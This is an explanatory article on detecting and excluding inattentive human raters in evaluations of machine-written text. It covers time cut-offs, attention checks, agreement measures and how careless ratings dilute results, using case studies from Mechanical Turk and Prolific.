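# Screening Out Inattentive Raters in Small Human Evaluations of AI-Generated Text

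## How small human evaluations work and what a careless rater does to them

In a human evaluation, people judge text that a computer program has written. Researchers who build or study language models, the programs behind chatbots, use these judgments to find out whether a summary is accurate, a story is coherent or a reply is helpful. The people judging are called raters, and the raters in one study make up its panel. A panel may be two or three colleagues or several hundred strangers hired online.

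Some raters hurry, and some, called inattentive raters, answer without reading or considering the text. Survey researchers have long studied the same behaviour under the names "careless" and "insufficient effort" responding. Screening means finding inattentive raters and leaving their answers out of the analysis.

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that the share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share using a language model as the judge rose from almost nothing to 46%. Researchers often test these automatic judges against human ratings, so careless ratings can distort those tests too.

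### A typical study

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new system writes better summaries than an old one. The team has both systems summarise the same 50 articles and shows the 100 summaries to raters in random order, without the systems' names. Several raters score each summary from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The team averages the scores for each summary, then for each system, and compares the two systems' averages. In the other common design, the pairwise choice, a rater sees both summaries of an article side by side and picks the better one, and the team counts how often raters pick the new system's summary.

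Human evaluations often use a five-point scale to rate qualities such as fluency, correctness, completeness or appropriateness, according to *Natural Language Generation* (2025). In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people had judged longer machine-written texts. Yes-or-no judgments appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise choices in 22% and Likert scales (ordered answers, such as 1 to 5) in another 22%. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median study had 3 raters and 170 texts or other samples. No paper used a power analysis, which calculates beforehand how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Only 6% mentioned filtering the data, for instance with attention checks.

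Some evaluations still use very small panels. In *SurveyWeave* (2026), three AI researchers rated automatically written literature surveys on a scale from 1 to 5. They completed 25 of their 45 assigned ratings and gave nothing below a 3. Each text received only one rating, so nobody can compare one rater's judgment with another's.

*Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) is at the larger end, with 350 people rating machine translations and 425 rating machine-written summaries. Raters used an online platform that showed them one text at a time. They had to score each text on every pair of opposed adjectives, using a seven-point scale for each pair, before moving on.

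### Why payment per task rewards speed

Teams that need more than a handful of raters usually hire them through an online marketplace. Many of the older studies used Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026. Prolific, another marketplace, pays participants a fixed reward for each completed study, however long they take. The researcher sets the reward based on an estimate of the time needed, and it must come to at least £6 or $8 an hour.

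Raters who are paid a fixed amount per task earn more per hour by rushing. If a researcher expects a task to take ten minutes and pays $2, a rater who takes ten minutes earns $12 an hour. One who clicks through in four minutes earns $30 an hour and can start the next task six minutes sooner.

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment on Mechanical Turk that compared ways of paying workers. The workers looked at graphs of a star's brightness and marked the dips that a passing planet would cause. Workers paid per graph spent about 21 seconds on each, compared with about 35 for those paid by the minute. The per-graph workers found fewer of the simulated planets (45% against 50%), and a smaller share of their marks was correct (66% against 71%). Hourly earnings were similar, so the way of paying probably mattered more than the amount.

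Marking graphs is a different task from rating prose, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The experiment also found pressure in the other direction, with many workers stopping early because they feared that their work was poor and that the researchers would reject it. Prolific also lets researchers refuse payment, under some conditions, for exceptionally fast work or failed attention checks, so raters on such platforms have a reason to avoid getting caught as well as a reason to rush.

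### The signals of inattention

Researchers can't observe attention directly, so they infer it from how long a rater took, how the rater answered questions with a known answer, and patterns across the rater's ratings. Most of the signals below come from survey research, and Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025) review them in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*.

| Signal | Example | A careless rater it can miss |
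|---|---|---|
| Time per item | A rater scores a 400-word story after 6 seconds | One who leaves the page open while doing something else |
| Total completion time | A rater finishes a 20-minute task in 4 minutes | One who rushes nearly every text but takes a long break |
| Instructed-response item | The question reads "select 2 here", and the rater selects 5 | One who reads the questions but skips the texts |
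| Control item | A rater gives a page of scrambled sentences 5 for coherence | One who skims just enough to notice nonsense |
| Straight-lining | A rater gives all 20 texts a 4 | One who picks numbers at random |
| Disagreement with others | A rater scores low whatever the rest of the panel scores high | One whose careless answers happen to match the panel's average |

Instructed-response items and control items are both attention checks, which are items with a known correct answer. An instructed-response item tests whether the rater read the question. A control item looks like any other item, but its text is plainly good or plainly bad, so the rater must at least glance at the text to pass. The closest equivalent in a questionnaire is an absurd statement that no attentive person would agree with, such as "I work 14 months in a year".

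A single failed attention check is weak evidence that a rater is careless. For studies of five minutes or more, Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* requires two failed checks before a researcher may reject a participant.

Straight-lining is a matter of degree. The simplest measure is the longest run of identical answers, but a rater can break a run by changing a single answer. Bowling and colleagues therefore also describe the standard deviation of a person's own answers. It is 0 for twenty identical answers and 0.22 if one of them changes by a point. A low value is suspicious only if the items should have received different answers. If all 20 texts are about equally good, an attentive rater may give them all a 4.

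### Agreement between raters

Disagreement between raters is usually assessed with a measure of inter-rater agreement, meaning how closely their scores match. Counting identical scores is not enough, because raters who mostly give 4s will often match by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It divides the average difference between raters' scores for the same text by the average difference expected if all the scores were shuffled among the texts, then subtracts the result from 1. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement no better than chance gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number. On a rating scale, the calculation normally squares each difference, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

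A single straight-liner, a rater who gives every text the same score, can sharply lower Krippendorff's alpha. If one rater scores four texts 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 2, 4, 4 and 4, alpha is 0.78. If the second rater instead gives every text a 4, alpha drops to 0.05, although three of the four pairs of scores are still within a point of each other.

Low agreement does not prove that a rater was careless, however. Mei and colleagues point out that it can also come from unclear instructions, or from a question on which thoughtful people differ. In a panel of three, the rater who disagrees with the other two may be the only one who read the text closely.

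### Three kinds of cut-off

To exclude a rater or a rating based on time, researchers must choose a cut-off. They set it in one of three ways.

A fixed cut-off sets the same minimum time for everyone. Bowling and colleagues describe a popular cut-off for questionnaires of two seconds per item, so a page of 20 questions should take at least 40 seconds. They warn that longer questions may need a longer limit, and a text of several paragraphs clearly does. Researchers can also base the cut-off on their own estimate of how long the whole task takes, but the rule then depends on the accuracy of that estimate. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) failed anyone who spent less than 70% of the estimated time.

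A cut-off relative to the panel's median completion time uses the raters' own times to estimate how long the task takes. Prolific's *Why was my submission rejected?* explains that the platform flags submissions "unrealistically below the median completion time", without giving a figure. MeasuringU, a research firm, removed people who took under 25% of the median, which would be under one minute if the median were four. This can fail when many raters rush. If six raters out of ten spend about 10 seconds on a page-long text, the median is close to 10 seconds, the limit is about 2.5 seconds, and all six stay in.

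A reading-speed cut-off sets a minimum rating time based on the length of the text. If nobody can properly read faster than 600 words a minute (a figure chosen only for illustration), a 300-word story takes at least 30 seconds and a 100-word reply at least 10. A fixed minimum of 30 seconds would suit the story but throw out many honest ratings of the reply. The reading-speed cut-off avoids this problem, and it doesn't depend on how the other raters behave. However, it relies on an assumed reading speed and allows no time for thinking. It can also wrongly flag a rater who sees the same source article twice and sensibly doesn't reread it.

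### What careless answers do to a result

Let d be the difference that attentive raters would find between the average scores of two systems. Let c be the share of raters who answer without regard to the text. Whatever numbers these raters choose, they give both systems the same average, so the difference among them is 0. The whole panel's difference is the weighted mean of the two groups:

(1 − c) × d + c × 0 = (1 − c)d

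Suppose attentive raters would give the old system 3.0 and the new one 3.5, so d = 0.5. If 40% of the panel is careless, the measured difference is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Pairwise preferences shrink in the same way. If attentive raters prefer the new system 70% of the time and careless raters pick at random, the panel prefers it 62% of the time, so its lead over an even split falls from 20 points to 12.

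A smaller difference is harder to tell from chance, and the number of raters a study needs grows with the square of the factor by which the difference shrinks. If the ratings vary as much as before, detecting a difference of 0.30 takes (0.5 / 0.3)² or about 2.8 times as many raters as detecting 0.5. With perfect screening, the team has to recruit only 1 / 0.6 or about 1.7 times as many, to make up for the 40% it discards.

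Suppose each rater scores one text from one system, and ratings have a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between systems at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 63 raters per system if all of them are attentive. If 40% are careless, it must recruit about 175 per system when it keeps everyone and about 105 when it screens perfectly.

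| Careless share c | Measured difference when d = 0.5 | Raters needed if everyone stays | Raters needed with perfect screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 0.40 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 40% | 0.30 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 0.20 | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |

In practice, c varies widely. Bowling and colleagues put notable carelessness at 5% to 15% of survey responses. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, cite estimates from 3% to 46%, depending on the sample and the detection method. For an ordinary questionnaire, 40% would be near the top of the range. Carelessness may be more common in paid text rating, and very short task times were common in at least one study on Mechanical Turk.

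The figure of 2.8 also depends on equal variance. Careless raters who pick evenly from 1 to 5 give more widely scattered scores than attentive raters, which raises the factor to about 4 in the worked example. If they instead give everything a 4, they add little scatter and the factor is about 2.1.

The same dilution occurs in other fields. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* explains that inattentive participants in survey experiments pull the estimated effect toward zero. Patients who do not take their assigned treatment cause a similar problem in clinical trials. The simulations in *Dichotomizing partial compliance and increased participant burden in factorial designs* show that analysing everyone as assigned always biases the result toward finding no effect, and that the bias grows as more patients fail to comply. *A framework for the design,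 conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* recommends enlarging the planned sample to allow for a realistic forecast of non-compliance.

Evaluations of text can't easily absorb such a loss. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated the most common design at a major 2019 conference on language technology, which used three workers and 100 items. With the variation typical of real ratings, that design could reliably detect only large differences, about a fifth of the scale's range or more, which is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. It could not reliably detect a true difference of 0.5 points even if every rater paid attention.

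### When carelessness moves the averages

Dilution is a predictable error because it shrinks real differences and never creates false ones. But careless answers also shift the averages themselves. In the worked example, suppose the careless 40% give everything a 4. The old system's average rises from 3.0 to 3.4 and the new one's from 3.5 to 3.7. The difference is 0.30, as the formula predicts, but both systems now look better than attentive readers found them. A team that evaluates a single system and reports "3.7 out of 5" has no second average that could reveal the problem.

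Whether a careless rater raises or lowers the average score depends on the rater's habit. Bowling and colleagues report that careless respondents tend to score nearer the midpoint of a scale, which lowers the average for anything that attentive people rate highly. Ertuna and colleagues found a different pattern among 1,112 Turkish university students who filled in a paper questionnaire in class. One item told them to choose "Neutral", and 126 (11.33%) chose something else. These students' answers to the other items differed systematically from their classmates', consistent with a tendency to agree with any statement, much as a rater might give every text a 4.

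Careless raters can make two equally good systems appear different. Suppose each system deserves a 3.0 and a separate panel rates each one. If 20% of one panel and 40% of the other give everything a 4, the averages are 3.2 and 3.4, and the second system appears better. Having the same raters judge both systems mostly prevents this, but a false difference can still arise if one system writes longer texts and raters skim those more.

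### The two errors of screening

Every screening cut-off keeps some careless raters or removes some careful ones. Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* that the response times of attentive and inattentive people overlap. Some careful readers are quick, and some careless ones take a long time because they leave the task and come back. Raising the minimum time therefore catches more careless raters but removes more quick, careful ones. Attention checks can also remove careful raters, because some people answer a check wrongly even after reading it aloud. Carelessness comes and goes within a session, so removing a rater entirely can discard good ratings from the first half of the task.

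If a screen catches 80% of careless raters and wrongly removes 10% of attentive ones, a panel of 100 raters, 40 of them careless, shrinks to 54 attentive and 8 careless. The measured difference rises from 0.30 to about 0.44. Counting the people it discards, the study needs about 2.1 times as many raters as it would with a fully attentive panel, compared with 1.7 times with perfect screening and 2.8 times with none.

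When only 10% of the panel is careless, the same screen does slightly more harm than good, because the study needs 1.27 times as many raters with screening and 1.23 times as many without it. This comparison leaves out any shift in the averages, which might justify screening anyway. Real screens may also be more accurate than this one. Ertuna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which removing inattentive participants could raise the chance of detecting an effect by 5 to 7 percentage points, despite the smaller sample.

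The result can depend on the cut-off because the balance does. A team that tries several cut-offs after seeing the ratings may unintentionally settle on the one that favours its system. Removing raters by a rule chosen after seeing the ratings is called post hoc exclusion. Bowling and colleagues advise fixing the cut-off before the analysis begins, and a team can prove it did so by preregistration, a dated public record of its rules made before data collection. Where possible, they recommend taking the cut-off from a pilot study with well-motivated participants, some of whom are asked to answer carelessly.

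## The 40-second cut-off: rating stories on Mechanical Turk

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate short stories and found that the workers barely agreed with one another. The researchers examined completion times only after finding this, so their cut-off of 40 seconds per story was a post hoc exclusion. Half of the stories came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that later models have far surpassed, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. But how the researchers measured time still matters wherever raters can open several tasks at once.

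### The experiments

The team took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum where people post story ideas for others to write. For each prompt it had a human story, cut to at most 150 words, and a GPT-2 story of similar length. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence (how well the sentences fit together), relevance to the prompt and likability. A full experiment gave 600 ratings on each scale. Workers were paid $0.20 per story and could take part in only one experiment.

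This was an ordinary design at the time. Of 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that the team surveyed, 24 used a five-point scale and 16 used three workers per text.

The team ran the experiment with human stories on three days, with identical settings. On Day 1, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.11 for likability to 0.27 for relevance. On Day 2, it was between −0.04 and 0.02 on all four scales, which is no better than chance. For comparison, three English teachers rated all 400 stories, the human ones first and GPT-2's a week later. Neither the workers nor the teachers knew that a machine had written some of the stories.

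### Why the platform's times were wrong

Mechanical Turk recorded when a worker accepted and submitted each task. Amazon's documentation page *Retrieving results* calls the difference a "rough approximation" of working time, because a worker may step away from the computer in between.

Workers also accepted several tasks at once. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, studied the logs of 2,676 workers and found that 61% had worked on tasks in parallel, although 70% of all tasks overlapped with no other. Workers did this to reserve tasks before somebody else took them, and the clock on a reserved task runs even before the worker starts on it.

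Reserving tasks is not a sign of carelessness, and hurrying alone isn't either. Workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) explained that very high pay attracts spammers, so attentive workers have to work faster to get any of the tasks.

Of the 45 papers in the survey, only one had reported how long workers really spent. Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *STORIUM*, had paid for two minutes per story passage, and the platform reported an average of ten. But the times between submissions showed that workers had accepted several tasks, waited a few minutes and submitted them in quick succession. Karpinska and colleagues used the same correction, counting the time from a worker's previous submission to the next one. For one worker, the platform reported a mean of 360 seconds per story, but the corrected mean was 22 seconds and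 the median 13.

Suppose a worker accepts three tasks within four seconds, submits nothing for six minutes, and then submits all three.

| Task | Accepted | Submitted | Platform's time | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:00:00 | 12:06:00 | 360 s | 360 s |
| 2 | 12:00:02 | 12:06:13 | 371 s | 13 s |
| 3 | 12:00:04 | 12:06:26 | 382 s | 13 s |

The mean time reported by the platform is 371 seconds. The first task has no earlier submission to count from, so its corrected time still includes the whole wait. This raises the corrected mean to 129 seconds, while the corrected median is 13 seconds. The study judged workers by their medians because such waits distort the mean.

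The correction can also go wrong in the other direction. A careful worker might open the three stories in three browser tabs, spend about two minutes reading and rating each, and only then press the three submit buttons. The timestamps would be identical, so the median would still be 13 seconds. Hara and colleagues, who wanted to estimate hourly wages, instead merged overlapping tasks into one session, running from the first acceptance to the last submission. Dividing the session by its three tasks gives 129 seconds each, which is right for the careful worker but far too high for one who spent the six minutes elsewhere. The worker with the 13-second median is hard to excuse this way, though, because even the mean was only 22 seconds.

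Researchers who control the rating page can record more than two timestamps. In *TurkScanner*, Saito, Chiang and colleagues (2019) had 84 workers install a browser extension that timed each task in several ways, then pick the most accurate time after each task. Across 7,608 tasks, workers chose the ordinary time from acceptance to submission for 50%, a timer they ran themselves for 33%, and the time the task's tab was in focus for 10%. They typed in their own figure for the remaining 7%. Focus time misses work done in other tabs, which is a serious flaw for tasks that send people to another website but a small one for rating a story already on the page.

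### What the rule removed

The rule removes all of a worker's ratings if their median corrected time is below 40 seconds. A careful worker can therefore rate one story quickly without losing their other ratings. But if a worker spends 60 seconds on each of two stories and 8 seconds on a third, the rule also keeps the 8-second rating.

Most workers rated only one or two stories, too few for a useful median. A worker who rated a single story has no earlier submission, so the correction cannot help, and that worker can pass by leaving the page open for 40 seconds.

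The rule removed about 42% of the ratings on average, ranging from 20% to 72% across the experiments. The paper's introduction gives 42% as the share of workers who took less than 40 seconds, while its analysis gives it as the share of ratings removed. The analysis is probably right, since it describes the calculation. The two shares could differ widely, because the workers who held many tasks at once often completed the most. For example, if 10 fast workers give 25 ratings each and 90 slower workers give the other 350, the rule removes 42% of the ratings but only 10% of the workers.

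A few workers each rated more than half of the 200 stories in an experiment, supplying at least a sixth of its 600 ratings. The share of ratings removed could therefore change a great deal depending on whether one such worker fell just above or below the 40-second cut-off, which may explain some of the wide range.

### Is 40 seconds too short to read a story?

The paper calls 40 seconds "a low bar" but does not derive it from a reading speed. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at an average of 260 words a minute, with most people between 200 and 320. The human-written stories averaged about 135 words, if each unit in the paper's computer count counts as a word.

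| Reading speed | Time for an average story | Left over from 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words a minute | 41 s | none |
| 260 words a minute | 31 s | 9 s |
| 320 words a minute | 25 s | 15 s |

The remaining time has to cover the prompt and four ratings. An average reader takes about 5 seconds to read a 20-word prompt, which leaves 4 seconds for all four ratings. Most people who read the whole story would therefore need more than 40 seconds. A fast reader would have about 11 seconds for the ratings, which is tight but possible, so the rule probably removed some honest workers too.

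Other figures from the study also suggest that 40 seconds was lenient. The teachers averaged 69.8 seconds on the human stories, and the researchers had assumed 50 to 55 seconds when they set the pay. Reading 135 words in 13 seconds, however, would require a speed of about 620 words a minute and leave no time for the prompt or the ratings. Brysbaert quotes the psychologist Miles Tinker, who considered 500 words a minute "very fast reading" even with easy material.

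Some later story studies have accepted ratings from fast raters. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), people read a story of 350 to 450 words and rated it on 11 aspects of creativity. The researchers flagged everyone who finished in under 120 seconds, reviewed those responses by hand and concluded that they came from genuine fast readers. An average reader needs 81 to 104 seconds to read such a story, so finishing slightly under the limit is plausible but finishing far under it is not.

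*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) presents a harder case. Seven people compared 60 pairs of stories, each story about 500 words long, on six qualities. The fastest took a median of 108 seconds per pair, which works out at more than 550 words a minute even if the ratings took no time. The researchers kept this person, citing extensive training in reading large amounts of text quickly, and also reported a steady pace with no sign of rushing towards the end. A steady pace is evidence against fatigue, but someone who skimmed every story from the start could also keep a steady pace.

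Another approach is to prevent fast answers. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) kept the button for leaving the story page locked for 45 seconds. The lock stops raters from saving time by clicking through, but it doesn't ensure that they read the story. It also makes inattentive raters harder to identify, because someone who would have left after 5 seconds now has the same 45-second time as a quick reader.

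### What the filter did to the scores

Karpinska and colleagues report filtered scores for one experiment, the human stories on Day 2.

| Scale | Human stories, Day 2, all workers | Human stories, Day 2, after the filter | Human stories, teachers | GPT-2 stories, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.86 | 4.04 | 4.50 | 3.94 |
| Coherence | 3.92 | 4.33 | 4.38 | 3.82 |
| Relevance | 3.71 | 3.74 | 3.82 | 3.44 |
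| Likability | 3.73 | 3.67 | 3.69 | 3.42 |

Filtering raised the coherence score by 0.41 points, about twice the largest difference between the three days' unfiltered scores. Grammar rose by 0.18, and the other two scales hardly changed. Filtering brought the scores closer to the teachers' on all four scales. Three teachers are not a perfect standard, but there would be no reason to expect this shift on every scale if the filter had removed ratings at random.

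If the filter removed 42% of the ratings on Day 2, as it did on average, the removed ratings would have averaged about 3.4 for coherence and 3.8 for likability, compared with 4.3 and 3.7 for those that were kept. The workers who took more time rated the stories much higher for coherence than for likability, but the fast ones didn't, as one would expect from people who hadn't read the stories.

Agreement was also worst on Day 2, so the filter may have had more to correct then than on other days. The researchers did not report alpha for the filtered results because too many ratings were missing, so it is unknown whether the filter improved agreement. If 42% of ratings are removed at random, only about a fifth of the stories keep all three ratings, and more than a third keep one or none.

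The filtered human scores are not directly comparable with GPT-2's, which still include all workers. With all workers included for both, the human stories led by only 0.10 on coherence, a gap that chance would produce about 9% of the time if workers rated the two kinds of story equally. Using the filtered human score would raise that lead to 0.51. On grammar, GPT-2 would go from 0.08 ahead to 0.10 behind.

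That comparison is unreliable because fast workers also rated GPT-2's stories, and the paper and its appendices report GPT-2's scores only with those workers included. Removing them could raise or lower GPT-2's scores. The teachers rated its grammar 4.56, so removing the fast workers might well raise the workers' 3.94 and eliminate the new lead for human grammar. The teachers rated its coherence 3.73, close to the workers' 3.82, so the coherence gap looks more likely to remain. At a minimum, the same rule has to apply to both kinds of story, and even then the comparison can be biased if the rule removes different sorts of raters from each.

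### Teachers slowed down and workers sped up

The teachers averaged 69.8 seconds on a human story and 87.3 on one by GPT-2, but the workers' average, corrected for overlapping tasks, fell from 135.3 seconds on Day 1 to 91.5 for GPT-2. Both changes were statistically significant.

The teachers said in interviews that they had spent time trying to work out what the author of a strange passage might have meant. They had also rated 200 stories by then, and that practice should have made them faster, so the slowdown is good evidence that the text was harder to judge. The evidence about the workers is weaker because a different group rated each kind of story, and the second group may simply have been quicker. The workers' average times are also longer than the teachers', even though many ratings came from very fast workers, probably because the corrected times still include some waits and breaks.

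A single time limit for both kinds of text can therefore have uneven effects. Careful readers take longer on incoherent writing, which puts them further above 40 seconds, while people who give up on it fall below. A rater who spends little time on a bad story isn't always careless. The teachers found relevance the easiest quality to rate in GPT-2's stories, many of which soon strayed from the prompt, and a rater may need only a few sentences to notice that.

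### Stricter entry requirements and side-by-side stories

Before looking at completion times, the team tried to screen out careless workers with the platform's own entry requirements. It ran the experiment with no requirements, then admitted only workers with more than 90% of their past work approved, then added a minimum of 1,000 approved tasks, and finally also required workers to be in an English-speaking country. Alpha for coherence rose from 0.02 to 0.06, then 0.08, then 0.14. For grammar, it stayed below 0.10 until the last step, when it reached 0.21. But all three days used the full set of requirements, including Day 2, when agreement vanished.

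Raising the requirements further, to an approval rate of at least 99% and 10,000 approved tasks, made little difference to speed. The 40-second rule would have removed 35% of those workers' ratings, compared with the usual 42%. The researchers suspect that approval rates do little to distinguish workers because the people who post tasks rarely reject work. They cite an estimate that 95% of workers had an approval rate of 98% or more.

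Changing the presentation helped much more. In one experiment, workers saw the human story and the GPT-2 story for the same prompt together and rated both. Without any filtering by time, the human stories scored higher by 0.44 on coherence (3.83 against 3.39), 0.79 on relevance and 0.49 on likability. The two kinds scored about the same on grammar, as they had with the teachers. When separate groups rated the two kinds, the human stories led on coherence by between 0.10 and 0.29, depending on the day.

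Karpinska and colleagues think that workers who see only incoherent stories start to grade generously, and that showing them a human-written story alongside corrects this. Showing both together also means that the same workers rate both kinds of story, but it does not seem to have made anyone more attentive, since alpha was still no higher than 0.20 on any scale.

The side-by-side leads were 62% to 68% of the teachers' leads on the same three scales. If attentive workers would have found the same differences as the teachers, the dilution formula (1 − c)d implies that 32% to 38% of ratings were careless, fairly close to the 42% that the time rule removed on average. The match is only suggestive, because attentive workers without a teacher's training might see smaller differences.

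The filter also changes the price comparison. Three workers' ratings of 200 stories cost $144, or 24 cents per worker per story, while the teachers' cost $187.50, or 31 cents. If 42% of the workers' ratings are unusable, the usable ones cost 41 cents each.

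## A cut-off based on reading speed: choosing between scientific abstracts

Juzek and Ward used a cut-off based on reading speed, rather than one fixed limit for every text, in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) and again in a larger experiment in 2025. They wanted to know why chatbots overuse words like "delve" and "intricate", and they suspected the human ratings used in training. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to write more like the preferred answers. If raters even slightly prefer texts with certain words, the model may learn to overuse those words.

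### Two rounds of the experiment

In the first round, 201 people in India chose between short biomedical abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 had rewritten. They were recruited through Prolific and paid about $15 an hour. In 5 of the 20 pairs, one abstract contained several overused words and the other had none. Participants showed no clear preference (p = 0.174).

After exclusions, only 1,822 ratings remained, about 40% fewer than the 3,015 there would have been if everyone had rated all 15 pairs meant for analysis. The researchers wrote that, given the pay, the high exclusion rate "came as a surprise". In the slides for *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?* (2025), a conference talk on this first round, they concluded that there had been "virtually no chance to get conclusive experimental results".

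The second round had 400 Prolific participants and was open to people in 29 countries, including Bangladesh, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because the workers who rate answers for AI companies often live in poorer countries. This time Juzek and Ward took their word list from Llama, a language model made by Meta. They compared a version trained on human preferences with one that wasn't, and listed the words that the preference-trained version used more. They made 30 pairs of abstracts of about 105 words each. One abstract in each pair, the buzzword version, had more of the listed words than the other.

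Each participant saw 25 pairs. Twenty were real, one was for calibration, two were instructed-response items and two checked the participant's English.

### The time rule

The rule starts from a minimum reading time, in milliseconds (ms):

minimum reading time = 225 + 25 × number of characters

A rating counts as too fast if it takes less than 40% of this minimum, and participants with five such ratings are excluded. An abstract of 700 characters has a minimum of 225 + 17,500 = 17,725 ms, or 17.7 seconds, so its cut-off is 7.1 seconds. A person would have to read at nearly 900 words a minute to finish its 105 words in that time.

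A participant has two abstracts to read, however, so it matters whether the formula counts the characters of one or both. In the first round, it used the "character length of an item", which taken literally means both, since each item was a pair of abstracts.

| Characters counted | Minimum reading time | Cut-off (40%) | Speed needed to read both abstracts by the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abstract (700) | 17.7 s | 7.1 s | nearly 1,800 words a minute |
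| Both abstracts (1,400) | 35.2 s | 14.1 s | nearly 900 words a minute |

Even the stricter interpretation is very lenient. Someone who reads at an ordinary 260 words a minute gets through about 61 words in 14.1 seconds, so they could read less than a third of the pair, choose, and stay in the study. By comparison, the fixed 40-second rule for short stories corresponds to about 200 words a minute.

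Most of the leniency comes from the 40%. Without it, people would have to read at under about 355 words a minute, only a little above the normal range for adults. The first round used 25% instead of 40%, so its cut-off corresponded to more than 1,400 words a minute.

The cited source for the first round's method is *Hot Topics Surrounding Acceptability Judgement Tasks* (Häussler and Juzek, 2017), in which people judged whether single sentences sounded acceptable. Häussler and Juzek took a minimum of 200 ms per word from earlier reading experiments. Because their shortest sentence had two words, they set a flat limit of 400 ms for every sentence, although most were much longer. A formula that counts characters is a clear improvement for abstracts, where a flat limit of 400 ms would catch almost nobody.

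Häussler and Juzek also used their limit during the task. Participants who repeatedly answered too fast saw a message to slow down, then a warning that they might not be approved. The share of uncooperative participants fell from 11% to between 3% and 4%. In their first round, Juzek and Ward also warned participants who went too fast. Such a warning can make careless raters more careful, but it can also teach them to wait a few seconds before clicking, which a time rule will not catch.

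Counting individual fast ratings can catch participants who rushed but also took a long break, whom a check on total completion time can miss. But a participant can still rush four pairs without being removed. The 213 people who stayed in the second round would have given 4,260 ratings if they had rated every real pair, but the analysis used 4,039. The missing 5% may include individual ratings dropped for being too fast, as in the first round.

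### Nearly half the panel removed

Of the 400 participants, 11 did not complete enough of the task, 158 failed the instructed-response items, and the speed rule removed 18 more. These 187 people, 46.8% of the panel, account for everyone excluded, so the language checks apparently removed nobody else.

This is a high rate for a language study. Häussler and Juzek cite 11% to 16% for an earlier study of sentence judgments and report up to 14.1% in their own. However, they also cite an estimate of up to 57% for a different kind of online task.

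The 18 people removed for speed had all passed the instructed-response items. Many of the 158 who failed those items may also have been too fast, so 18 may undercount the people who broke the speed rule. The exact speed cut-off still mattered much less than the attention checks, which removed almost nine times as many people.

A different Prolific study removed far fewer raters. For *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) recruited 230 UK-born people whose first language was English. Each rated 21 pairs of short tweets that differed in the spelling of one word. The researchers removed 13 people (5.7%), 10 for taking too long and 3 for giving a location outside the UK, but none for being too fast.

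The researchers' time rule flagged anyone whose total time fell outside the middle half of the panel's times by more than 1.5 times the width of that middle half. Such a rule often can't catch fast raters, because its lower limit can be below zero. If the middle half took between 7 and 12 minutes, for example, the lower limit is 7 − 1.5 × 5, or −0.5 minutes. The fastest person took 4.2 minutes, less than half the median of 8.9, and the researchers judged that to be long enough.

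The gap between 5.7% and 46.8% is therefore weak evidence about which panel paid more attention. Tweets take less effort than abstracts, and Nguyen and Rosseel checked for straight-lining and read the answers to open questions but mention no attention checks. A reading-speed formula wouldn't have helped them much either. For two tweets of 30 characters each, Juzek and Ward's cut-off is 0.7 seconds, less than anyone needs to move two sliders. The formula allows almost no time for the rating itself, which matters most when the text is short.

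### Passing the checks by guessing

An instructed-response item in these experiments looked like a normal pair, but its text contained an instruction, such as "This is not a real item, please click on the left button" in the first round. With two buttons, someone who clicks at random passes one such item half the time and both items a quarter of the time.

In the first round, failing one of the two items was enough to exclude a person. The second round probably used the same rule. If exclusion had required two failures, the items would have caught only a quarter of random clickers, and it would have taken about 632 of them to produce 158 exclusions, but the whole panel had only 400 people.

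If one failure was enough to exclude someone and all 158 people excluded this way were random clickers, they were about three quarters of the random clickers in the panel. The panel would then have had about 211 random clickers, of whom about 53 passed. The speed rule then removed 18 people. Even if all 18 were random clickers, 35 would have remained, or 16% of the 213 people whose ratings counted.

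The estimate of 53 is close to a worst case, because some of the 158 may have read most of the text but missed the instruction. If a quarter of them did, about 40 random clickers would have passed.

More answer options or more checks would make guessing much harder:

| Check | Chance that a random clicker passes | Random clickers who pass for every 158 caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 item, two options | 50% | 158 |
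| 2 items, two options | 25% | 53 |
| 4 items, two options | 6% | 11 |
| 1 item, five options | 20% | 40 |
| 2 items, five options | 4% | 7 |

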